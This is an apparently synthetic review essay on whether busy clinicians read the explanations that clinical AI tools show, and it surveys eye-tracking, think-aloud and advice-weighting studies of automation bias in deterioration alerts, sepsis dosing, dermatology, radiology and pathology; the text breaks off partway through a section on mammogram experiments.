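# Do Busy Clinicians Read AI Explanations? Automation Bias, Time Pressure and the Minimum a Clinical AI Tool Should Show

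## Clinical AI tools, their explanations and the clinician's task

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, an alert, a reading of a scan or a written answer to a question. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating such software, traces it back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which ran on written rules that a doctor could follow step by step. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a program works out from past patient records which patterns go with which outcomes. The resulting formula can be too complex for anyone to follow, so developers have added a reason next to the advice, which the field calls an explanation. Much of the case for explanations is the safety argument that a clinician who can see why the software gave its advice should be able to tell when the advice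 is wrong.

Suppose a doctor on a general medical ward is halfway through her afternoon round when her phone alerts her that one of her patients, an elderly man with pneumonia, has crossed a threshold on the hospital's deterioration score. The screen shows a score of 68 out of 100 above a bar chart of how much his breathing rate, oxygen requirement, heart rate and age contributed to it. She has about a minute to decide whether to go to his bed, phone his nurse, call for help or finish with the patient in front of her.

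The scene is invented, but every part of it exists in real hospitals. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 used by hundreds of hospitals. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 measures in the patient's record. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and physician. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) reports that physician teams there looked after 12 patients on average and 20 at most, and spent most of the day walking between units with the record on a mobile device.

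After an alert, Stanford's procedure called for the clinician to examine the patient, judge whether the alert was accurate, and then meet the rest of the team to agree on the likely cause, check vital signs, airway and intravenous access, and decide what to do if the patient got worse. The clinician has to fit reading a chart of contributing factors around these tasks. The number of alerts also adds to the workload. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals, the larger of which generated roughly 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, or about 410 a day.

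Most such alerts are false alarms. When the Stanford team tested the index on 6,232 hospital stays, a threshold of 65 gave a positive predictive value of 0.20, meaning that one flagged patient in five needed intensive care or the rapid response team (the staff who rush to a deteriorating patient) within the next 6 to 18 hours. Sensitivity was also 0.20, so about four in five of these emergencies came without a warning in that window. The team chose not to show clinicians the raw score because a patient scoring 75 was not reliably at higher risk than one scoring 68. The alert gave the "1 in 5" figure instead.

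### Three kinds of tool

Risk scores and alerts work from the patient's record. Some are simple, such as the Brisbane system, Q-ADDS, which turns a single set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. Others, such as COMPOSER, use neural networks. COMPOSER estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis (a disordered response to infection that damages the organs) within four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two San Diego emergency departments. A nurse who opened the chart of a patient at risk saw an alert with the model's "top reasons", and could answer that she suspected no infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. The trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical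 Decision Support* describes a much barer display, a red, yellow, green or grey icon in the patient list that shows the level of risk without giving a reason.

A few tools that use the same kind of data recommend a treatment. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested intensive care doctors with a fictional system that proposed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

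Image-reading tools take a scan or photograph and return a label, a measurement or a mark, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray or a stage of dementia from a brain scan. The clinician can check the result directly by looking at the same image. A 31-variable score is harder to check because nobody can recompute it at the bedside.

A doctor can describe a patient to a language model and ask which antibiotic to give. The reply usually contains advice and justification in the same paragraph. *Black Box Warning*, an article on using these models for infectious disease consultation, identifies confabulations, or false statements in fluent text, as a problem and considers them easy for users to overlook.

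### Forms of explanation

Five forms account for most of what clinicians see.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Breathing rate and oxygen requirement contributed most to this score." |
| Heat map | A red patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier patients with comparable readings, and what happened to them |
| Confidence score | "Pneumonia, 62% certain" |
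| Written rationale | "Avoid gentamicin, because this patient's kidney function is falling." |

Feature importance charts often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The sepsis tool in *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* uses them. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and an average predicted risk of 10%. For one patient, heart rate alone would raise the prediction to 16%, blood lactate alone would raise it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 30%. Heart rate adds 6 percentage points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. Lactate adds 10 or 14, so its value is 12. The two values sum to the 20 points that separate this patient from the average. They explain how the model reached its prediction but don't identify what is wrong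 with the patient. The people Blythe and colleagues interviewed wanted insight into the causes of deterioration, which the paper notes most risk models cannot provide.

Many explanations are also approximations. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, separates models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, from opaque models that need a second, simpler model to estimate what drove a given output. In one of her cases, developers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia and applied the same explanation method, LIME, to each. The brain regions that LIME marked as important overlapped only partly across the three networks. The marking a clinician sees is an estimate of the network's behaviour, and it can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

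A confidence score is easy to mistake for a risk score. "30% risk of sepsis" is a prediction about the patient, while a confidence score indicates how far to trust that prediction. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple form of confidence signal to reduce false alarms. Their software, COMPOSER, labels a case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction if the patient's data look too unlike its training data.

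All five forms concern one piece of advice about one patient, whereas model documentation describes the whole tool, covering its purpose, training data, tested accuracy and the patients it suits. For example, the entry for AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* in the Coalition for Health AI's public registry lists the product's version, regulatory clearance and restriction to ward patients aged 18 or over. Documentation can have serious gaps. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, the vendor of the Epic index does not report how well the index performs by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

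The bar chart on the doctor's phone shows which readings raised this man's score. It cannot show the model's record, which is that four in five such alerts are false alarms. She could use that fact in the minute she has. Documentation of this kind need not stay in a manual, since Stanford put that fact in the alert itself.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for contrary evidence or giving it due weight. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, reproduces the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a clinical example, a nurse educator in Brisbane told Blythe's team that she had seen colleagues become so convinced of sepsis after a warning named it that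 they missed an obvious, unrelated cause.

Mosier's definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of a doctor who follows a language model and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants could make this error by overlooking a dangerous prescription when the software raised no alert. Similarly, Brisbane nurses said that ward staff had hesitated to call the emergency team for patients who worried them because the score was still below the threshold.

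Karraz and Shahin would limit the term automation bias to cases where the software gives advice. They propose a separate name, "AI Omission Trust", for treating the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is safe. For example, if an X-ray reader detects 95% of lung nodules, a radiologist who sees "no findings" searches less carefully, and the patient may have one of the 5% that the software misses. Karraz and Shahin acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the two concepts can be measured separately. Until someone does, Mosier's wider definition seems preferable, since the clinician has stopped looking in both situations. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an alert that never fired leaves nothing in the record for an investigator to find.

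Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a doctor gives the dangerously high dose of noradrenaline that a tool recommends. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest without giving a reason. Dispatchers in a trial seem to have largely disregarded the alerts. Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have contributed, but so may poor training and the many false alerts, and no study has examined why.

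Uncritical acceptance does no visible harm as long as the advice is right, so a researcher who wants to detect over-reliance has to give clinicians some advice known to be wrong. Deciding what counts as wrong takes judgement. Nagendran's team used deliberately extreme doses for their unsafe cases and concede that any line between safe and unsafe dosing is partly arbitrary. It is even harder to decide whether a probability is wrong. A "1 in 5" warning is not wrong just because the patient stays well, although the doctor who interrupted her round for it will probably count it as a false alarm.

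### The safety argument in four steps

People want explanations for several reasons, including acceptance by staff, detection of biased models and honest conversation with patients. The narrower safety argument, as Nagendran and colleagues set it out, is that clinicians can use the reason behind a suggestion to "debug" it and so avoid following unsafe advice.

For that to happen on the ward, the doctor has to do four things. She has to look at the bar chart, even though she could act on the number alone. She has to understand it, including that a long bar shows an influence on the score, not a diagnosis. She has to compare it with the patient by checking the readings against what she finds at the bedside or already knows of his history. And if the comparison shows the advice is wrong, she has to change her decision.

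The explanation works only if all four steps succeed, so moderate losses at each step compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the explanation would work in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured all four rates for one tool.

The argument is strongest when the software has used a bad reading. Blythe's interviewees mentioned false alerts caused by a single mistaken breathing rate. A chart with one very long bar for breathing rate would point the doctor to the fault, and she could count the patient's breaths herself in thirty seconds. Explanations help less when every reading is correct but the context is missing. One junior doctor described patients whose blood pressure is always low but who feel well. A bar marked "low blood pressure" would be accurate for such a patient, but the doctor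 would still need his earlier readings to see that the alert meant little. When the software raises no alert, there is usually no explanation to read, so the argument barely applies to omission errors. At Stanford's threshold, the software raised no alert for most of the emergencies.

Doctors and nurses also reject bad advice without help from an explanation, because they examine the patient and find that the advice does not fit. The benefit of an explanation is therefore the number of extra errors clinicians catch with it, minus any they accept because a plausible reason reassured them. Measuring this requires a comparison group that sees the same advice with no explanation.

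Clinicians ask for explanations. Doctors in Brisbane wanted to see the size and direction of each factor's effect, perhaps in colour, on one screen with trends and medications, while nurses cared more about what a given score required them to do. These requests are weak evidence of whether clinicians use explanations during a busy shift. Different kinds of study cover the four steps involved in use. Eye-tracking studies help show whether clinicians look at an explanation. Tests of particular displays help show whether they understand a reason and check it against the patient. Experiments that record a decision before and after the advice help show whether they change their minds.

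## Whether clinicians look at the explanations

If most clinicians act on a score without looking at the chart that explains it, the quality of the chart hardly matters. Researchers have studied how much attention clinicians give explanations by tracking their eyes, recording their screens and asking them to think aloud. Most of this work took place in simulations or arranged sessions, where clinicians have more time than they do on a shift.

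### Intensive care doctors on a simulated ward

The most detailed evidence comes from Nagendran and colleagues, who built a mock intensive care bay in London for their fictional sepsis dosing tool. The bay had a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large television that showed the AI's advice, and an experimenter played the bedside nurse. The 19 physicians wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. Their intensive care experience averaged 3.6 years and ranged from two months to 14 years.

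Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. After examining the patient and the data, the physician told the nurse how much fluid and noradrenaline to give over the next hour. The television then displayed the AI's doses with an explanation in each corner, and the physician confirmed or changed the prescription. The AI's doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. The doses for the first patient were always safe, so that physicians would not distrust the tool from the start.

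The four explanations resembled ones that developers use for real dosing systems. The first was a sentence describing how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives. The second was a panel showing the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. The third was a chart ranking the five pieces of patient data that had most influenced the advice, and the fourth was a text description of the three past cases that had most shaped the system's learning.

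The glasses recorded gaze fixations, brief pauses of the eye on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). They had evidently noticed something odd. But they fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, and the margins of error overlapped. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommended doses. They found no sign that physicians relied on the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

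Some simple arithmetic on the published averages gives a slightly different picture.

| Part of the AI screen | Fixations, safe advice | Fixations, unsafe advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 704 | 962 | 258 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 | 19 |
| Four explanations together (calculated) | 300 | 376 | 76 |
| Rest of the screen, mainly the doses (calculated) | 404 | 586 | 182 |

About two-fifths of the physicians' fixations on the screen were on the explanations. The explanations account for roughly 30% of the increase, which is hard to reconcile with "almost entirely". The team's calculation after the experiment suggested that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference of this size. The result is therefore weak evidence that attention to explanations does not change when advice is unsafe, and it is no evidence that physicians ignore them.

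The physicians also had plenty of time, spending an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. Their average fixation on each surface in the room lasted at least 135 milliseconds, so 94 fixations amount to about 13 seconds on one explanation and 50 seconds on all four. The doctor with the deterioration alert has about a minute for the whole decision.

Two features of the design gave the physicians little reason to study the explanations. For any given patient, the explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so an experienced physician could reject them on sight. An explanation could reveal more about a subtler error, although fewer physicians would then suspect that anything needed explaining. All four explanations appeared together, so the experiment did not measure how much attention each would attract alone.

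The same group also reported what 38 intensive care physicians did in this simulation. The average fixation counts, 960 and 700, are nearly the same as those for the 19, so the two analyses probably share much of their eye-tracking data and do not confirm each other independently. The larger analysis also includes the physicians' decisions. At the end of each case, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically. Physicians would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. About six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead with neither an objection nor a request for help.

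Asking a colleague seems to have been an important safeguard. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of the unsafe cases before they saw the advice and in 57% afterwards. Those with less than five years' experience asked for one more often than their seniors (65% against 25%). Physicians' attention to the chart, the monitor and the mannequin was not statistically significantly higher after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The researchers take this to mean that physicians made no outward attempt to "debug" the recommendation.

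A more charitable reading is possible, because every physician had examined the patient and chosen a dose minutes earlier, and could compare the AI's figure with that dose from memory. Someone who already knows that a patient needs a small dose of noradrenaline can reject a huge one without rereading the chart. A ward doctor whose phone shows her a score before she has seen the patient has no estimate of her own to compare it with, so the 83% may make tools that work this way look better than they are.

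### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

AI advice is easier to check when it concerns an image, because the evidence is on the same screen. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they sorted 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. In the first round, the AI gave only its diagnosis. The second round used the same photographs and added an explanation that named a recognised feature of the lesion and marked its location.

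In the round that showed only the AI's diagnosis, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per case when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they did not. In the round that added explanations, they made 16.7 and 22.7. An average fixation lasted 0.31 seconds, so they looked for about four to seven seconds per case. Dermatologists made about five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the AI in both rounds, which suggests that the explanations did little to change how hard they looked at a disputed case. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds.

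These counts do not separate the explanation from the photograph, so the two or three extra fixations in the second round might come from reading the explanation or from having more on the screen. The researchers sorted cases by the dermatologist's final answer, so it is also unclear whether dermatologists looked longer because they disagreed or came to disagree because they looked longer. Diagnostic accuracy was slightly higher in the second round, but the dermatologists had already seen the photographs.

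A newer experiment, reported in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), tested an explanation meant to send people back to the image. Fifty-six people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the 24 X-rays. Only half the participants had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card that named the part of the X-ray to inspect and the visible signs of fluid but gave no diagnosis.

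When the advice was wrong, participants with the button moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3), but the share of their time spent on it did not change, so they seem to have done more of the same checking. They rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% in the other group. Han and colleagues avoid presenting this small difference as better diagnosis.

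The published percentages also set an upper limit on how often participants opened the card. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the advice by enlarging the X-ray, inspecting part of it closely or opening the card. Participants with the button accepted wrong advice without checking in 31.0% of cases. They rejected it after checking in 25.0% and, by subtraction, without checking in 31.5%. They therefore had no recorded check in 62.5% of wrong-advice cases, so they opened the card in at most 37.5%.

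That ceiling is low, given that the button was the main new thing on the screen. It suggests that if clinicians have to click to see an explanation, they will leave it closed in most cases where the advice is wrong. The extra eye movements are still encouraging, because people looked back at the X-ray more even though they rarely opened the card. Perhaps reading a few explanations taught them where to look, or seeing the button reminded them to check. The experiment cannot show which.

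### What a fixation can show

Vision is sharpest where the eye fixates, so a fixation on a bar chart is good evidence that the clinician could see the bars clearly. It does not show that she understood them, compared them with the patient or let them affect her decision. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking cannot reveal why someone looked at something. Many fixations may mean interest, but they may equally mean confusion or a search for something hard to find. Han and colleagues add that frequent switching between advice and image can be a sign of uncertainty or of a screen that takes effort to use.

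In the intensive care experiment, Nagendran's team compared the gaze each explanation received with the amount expected by chance given its visible size. The text about three past cases received 6.1 times the expected amount, the most of the four, and the chart of influential data received 3.3 times, the least. Yet physicians rated the past cases by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. A likely reason is that text takes more fixations to read than a chart, however useful it is, so an awkward explanation can attract more gaze than a clear one.

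The number of fixations did not correlate with the usefulness rating for any of the four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate explanations only by asking users. That seems right, but the result is also a reason not to dismiss users' opinions in favor of gaze data. A physician who grasps a chart in two glances will have a low fixation count and can still be right to rate the chart as useful.

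Blink rate is a rough second measure of attention, because people tend to blink less when they concentrate. The intensive care physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor, and about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations. They may have concentrated less on the AI's output, which a fixation count would not show.

Fixation counts also depend on the equipment. Chanda's team used ordinary webcams for some dermatologists and a dedicated eye tracker for others. On the same task, when the AI showed only its diagnosis and the dermatologist agreed with it, the webcams recorded 8.2 fixations per case and the eye tracker 19.4. The people and surroundings also differed, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap, but raw counts from different experiments are clearly a poor basis for comparison. Comparisons within one experiment,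 such as between safe and unsafe advice, are more reliable.

### Explanations in use

The best evidence about daily practice would be software logs showing how often staff open an explanation on ordinary shifts, and whether the advice in those cases was right. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports similar data on a small scale. Its tool, AICare, estimates the risk of death for people with kidney failure and of preterm birth in pregnancy. It plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a summary from a language model. The tool is in use at the Chinese hospitals that took part, but the data come from screen recordings of arranged sessions in a quiet office.

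The recordings covered nine senior clinicians and three junior ones. The seniors paged through the list of risk factors 2.0 times on average, compared with 0.9 for the juniors. They also hovered over points on the risk curve more often (2.1 times versus 0.6) and switched more often between the historical and current views (1.7 times versus 0.4). Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the AI's logic and the juniors as using its display to organise their own analysis.

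A mouse resting on a curve is weak evidence that a clinician was evaluating the AI's reasoning, but the interviews offer some support. One chief physician objected that the written summary cited digestive disease when the underlying data recorded none, an error the physician could catch only by reading the summary and checking it. But a researcher had told every participant beforehand that the AI could be wrong and that its output needed human verification. Few clinicians get that reminder before each shift, so they probably check less in ordinary use than the recordings show.

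A language model gives its advice and explanation in the same text, so clinicians have to pick out the advice. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 American clinicians think aloud over video calls as they worked through two difficult cases from real patient records. In 86% of the encounters the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses, and in 70% they scanned the answer selectively. One described "skimming until I see the number or the drug name I care about". Another typed in a detailed patient history, scrolled quickly through the reply, paused at a dosing table and went straight back to the case. The parts the clinicians skipped included the model's reasoning and its discussion of alternatives.

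The 70% figure depends on researchers' judgement of what clinicians said and did, since nobody tracked their eye movements, but it fits the clinicians' own accounts. Several said they had settled on a plan before consulting the model and read only far enough to find support for it. This habit protects them from adopting the model's plan wholesale, but it can also make them miss reasons against their own.

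Reading habits also varied with the task. Rahdari and colleagues asked the last five clinicians to write the model a referral note, as they would to a human specialist. These clinicians checked whether the reply had grasped the main problem, and some criticised the order of its steps. They were different people from the first seven, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clinicians skim partly because they are using the model as a reference book.

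The same five clinicians looked at 14 mock-up screens that presented the AI's reasoning in different ways. They preferred tables, cards and scores that showed everything at once, and disliked designs that made them zoom or click for more. One said they would lose the big picture once they started opening things. This preference fits the chest X-ray experiment, where card-opening was low even at its highest. The clinicians also discussed voice, which the researchers did not test. Spoken advice seemed poorly suited to decisions because listeners have to hear it in order and cannot skip ahead. The researchers did not measure what the clinicians would read on a finished dashboard during real work or remember from a spoken answer.

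Clinicians who look at advice may also accept only part of it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians an AI tool that recommended sepsis treatments for real patient cases and explained its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the tool and some trusted it, but they often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might start noradrenaline now but hold back fluid until the next blood test. A log that marks each recommendation as accepted or rejected would not show this partial acceptance. The explanations generally raised clinicians' confidence in the AI, which would be dangerous if the advice were wrong.

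Some researchers have interviewed staff who use sepsis tools. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied clinicians' experiences with the deployed system TREWS. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed emergency department physicians about Sepsis Watch. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed resident doctors and nurses about Epic's tool. Such interviews are a good way to learn how an alert fits into a shift, but they are a poor substitute for logs for finding out who reads the explanation, because people have to report their own attention from memory. The physicians in Nagendran's experiment rated the explanations right after the session, yet their ratings were unrelated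 to where they had looked.

### Wanting explanations and using them

Clinicians say they want explanations, as the doctors in Brisbane did. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked what clinicians would do if the explanation were unreliable. They showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses a prototype that predicted deterioration. Two standard explanation methods gave different lists of factors, or the same factors in a different order, for the same correct alert.

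The mismatch bothered the interviewees surprisingly little, as long as the alert was accurate. They would usually respond to an alert by examining the patient, whichever list was right. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Another, while suggesting where on the screen an explanation might go, asked whether staff would want one at all. Half of the interviewees thought explanations should be simple, short and optional.

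Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a tool is new and matter less once staff know it and have seen it perform well. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred it rather than observed it. None of the interviewees reported using an AI-driven tool. Eleven had experience with simpler decision support, such as rule-based scores, and three worked with paper charts. To show that staff use explanations less over time, a study would have to follow them for months after a tool arrived.

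Two interviewees also expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff. In the AICare sessions, junior clinicians did rate the tool's features as more useful than senior clinicians did (85 against 76 out of 100), but the three juniors on the recordings explored those features less. With so few juniors recorded, this could be due to who happened to take part. If the pattern holds, junior clinicians may question explanations less than senior clinicians do, even though they say they find them more useful.

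Clinicians can sincerely ask for explanations that they rarely open, because catching errors is only one reason to want them. One of Rahdari's clinicians liked a diagram of the AI's reasoning because it would help a doctor explain the decision to someone else, which it could do even if doctors opened it once a month. Developers who cite clinicians' requests to support the safety argument are therefore treating a wish for explanations as evidence that clinicians will use them to catch errors.

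A defender of explanations can reply that occasional use is enough. A drug leaflet is worth having even if a doctor does not reread it every time she prescribes the drug. Similarly, skimming 70% of answers is reasonable as long as clinicians slow down for the hard cases. Some evidence supports this view. Six of Rahman's interviewees linked the need for an explanation to the complexity of the patient or the decision. One of Rahdari's clinicians would "probably read" the model's full answer if unsure about the case. Chanda's dermatologists looked longest at the lesions where they disagreed with the AI.

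This reply works only if clinicians feel unsure when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance happens when wrong advice looks right, and a clinician who notices nothing wrong has no reason to open the explanation. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants with the "View evidence" button accepted wrong advice without any recorded check almost a third of the time. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice about 20 patients, and the doctor senses a problem with 12 of them. Reading the explanations for those 12 may confirm her suspicions, but it cannot help the other eight patients, because she accepted the advice about them without question.

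If clinicians read explanations only occasionally, the explanations help more against under-reliance than over-reliance. A doctor who doubts correct advice is likely to look for the reason behind it, and a good reason may stop her from rejecting it. That would benefit patients, although it is not the benefit claimed in the safety argument. Hospitals could find out which benefit they are getting by logging whether staff open each explanation and later checking whether the advice was right.

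## How AI advice changes a clinical decision

A clinician can skip an AI tool's explanation and still change a treatment decision because of its advice. To measure this effect, researchers usually ask for her judgement twice, once without the advice and once with it, and compare both answers with the correct one.

### Right answers that become wrong

In a negative consultation, a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review of research in healthcare and other fields, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed measuring automation bias by the rate of negative consultations. This rate excludes cases the clinician would have got wrong anyway, so it comes close to counting only the errors that the software introduced.

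The rate at which wrong advice leads doctors to give up a right answer depends heavily on what the researcher divides by. Suppose a tool advises a doctor on 100 patients and is wrong about ten. On her own, she would have been right about eight of those ten, but after seeing the advice, she gives up the right answer for four. That is 4% of all the patients, 40% of the ten who received wrong advice, and 50% of the eight she would have been right about.

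| Cases in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with advice | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Cases with wrong advice where she was right at first | 4 of 8 | 50% |

All three rates describe the same doctor. If the tool were wrong about 30 patients and she gave in just as readily, the first rate would triple to 12% and the other two would stay the same. A hospital can use the first rate to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular tool. But that rate covers all cases and may be low only because the tool is seldom wrong, so the other two are better measures of how easily wrong advice sways the doctor.

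*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct first answer, as a share of all cases. In the study, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. In another 29, correct advice led participants to fix a wrong first answer.

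When participants followed the AI across the 25% line, they ended up on the wrong side slightly more often than the right one. Yet their estimates were, on average, closer to the truth with the AI. Both results can hold because a small error near the line can change the classification even when a larger error far from it does not.

Some of the 38 may also be due to chance. People who judge a difficult image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their answers even without advice. No group in this experiment repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers would have turned wrong anyway.

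### Weight of advice

A count of negative consultations records only whether an answer crossed a line. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the AI's. Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 40%, and her final answer is 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the AI's estimate.

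Rosbach's team used 25% as the cut-off because direct DNA sequencing, a test that helps doctors choose a cancer drug, can miss a mutation when the share of tumour cells is lower. In the example, any weight of advice above 0.25 moves the pathologist's estimate past the cut-off, because 25 is a quarter of the way from 20 to 40. If the true share is 20%, she was right that the sample was unsuitable, and the advice made her wrong. If the true share is 35%, the advice corrected her mistake. Weight of advice therefore measures how much the advice influenced her, but researchers need the true answer to tell whether it helped.

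How much weight people should give advice is also hard to determine. If an adviser is independent and as good as the person deciding, it is sensible to move halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of cancer risk estimates in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's figure. The doctors' higher figure is evidence of bias only if the AI's estimates were less accurate than their own.

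The formula gives no result when the first answer equals the advice. It goes below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. To avoid values outside the range, Rosbach's team used a version that ignores direction. It divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. If the pathologist had reacted against the AI and dropped from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5. The revised one gives 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25, which looks like mild reliance. The team's average of 0.51 may therefore include some movement away from the advice.

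### Evidence from older software

Studies of simpler decision support before current AI found that wrong advice could lead people to change a correct judgement to a wrong one. These changes, called negative consultations, made up 6% to 11% of cases in the research that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. Rosbach and colleagues identify five of the underlying studies, published between 1999 and 2006, and note that these mostly involved choices between fixed options and seldom involved images. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate in their own study, 7%, but the similarity could be a coincidence, because a rate across all cases depends on how often each tool was wrong.

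Rosbach's team also reports that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%, citing Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017). This is a relative increase, so if doctors would get 20 of 100 cases wrong without software, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. Lyell and Coiera caution that researchers report automation bias in very different ways and that few studies tested it statistically against a control condition.

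Rates look much higher than the 6% to 11% when researchers count only the cases with wrong advice, but the figures are compatible because the denominators differ. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made commission errors in 52% to 66% of the cases designed to provoke them, depending on the type of task. Incorrect software also increased omission errors by roughly a quarter to a third. *Black Box Warning* cites an example from practice, in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs for it.

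### Mammograms with planted errors

To test automation bias with AI, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

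The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist would therefore read about two correctly, and a very experienced one five or six.

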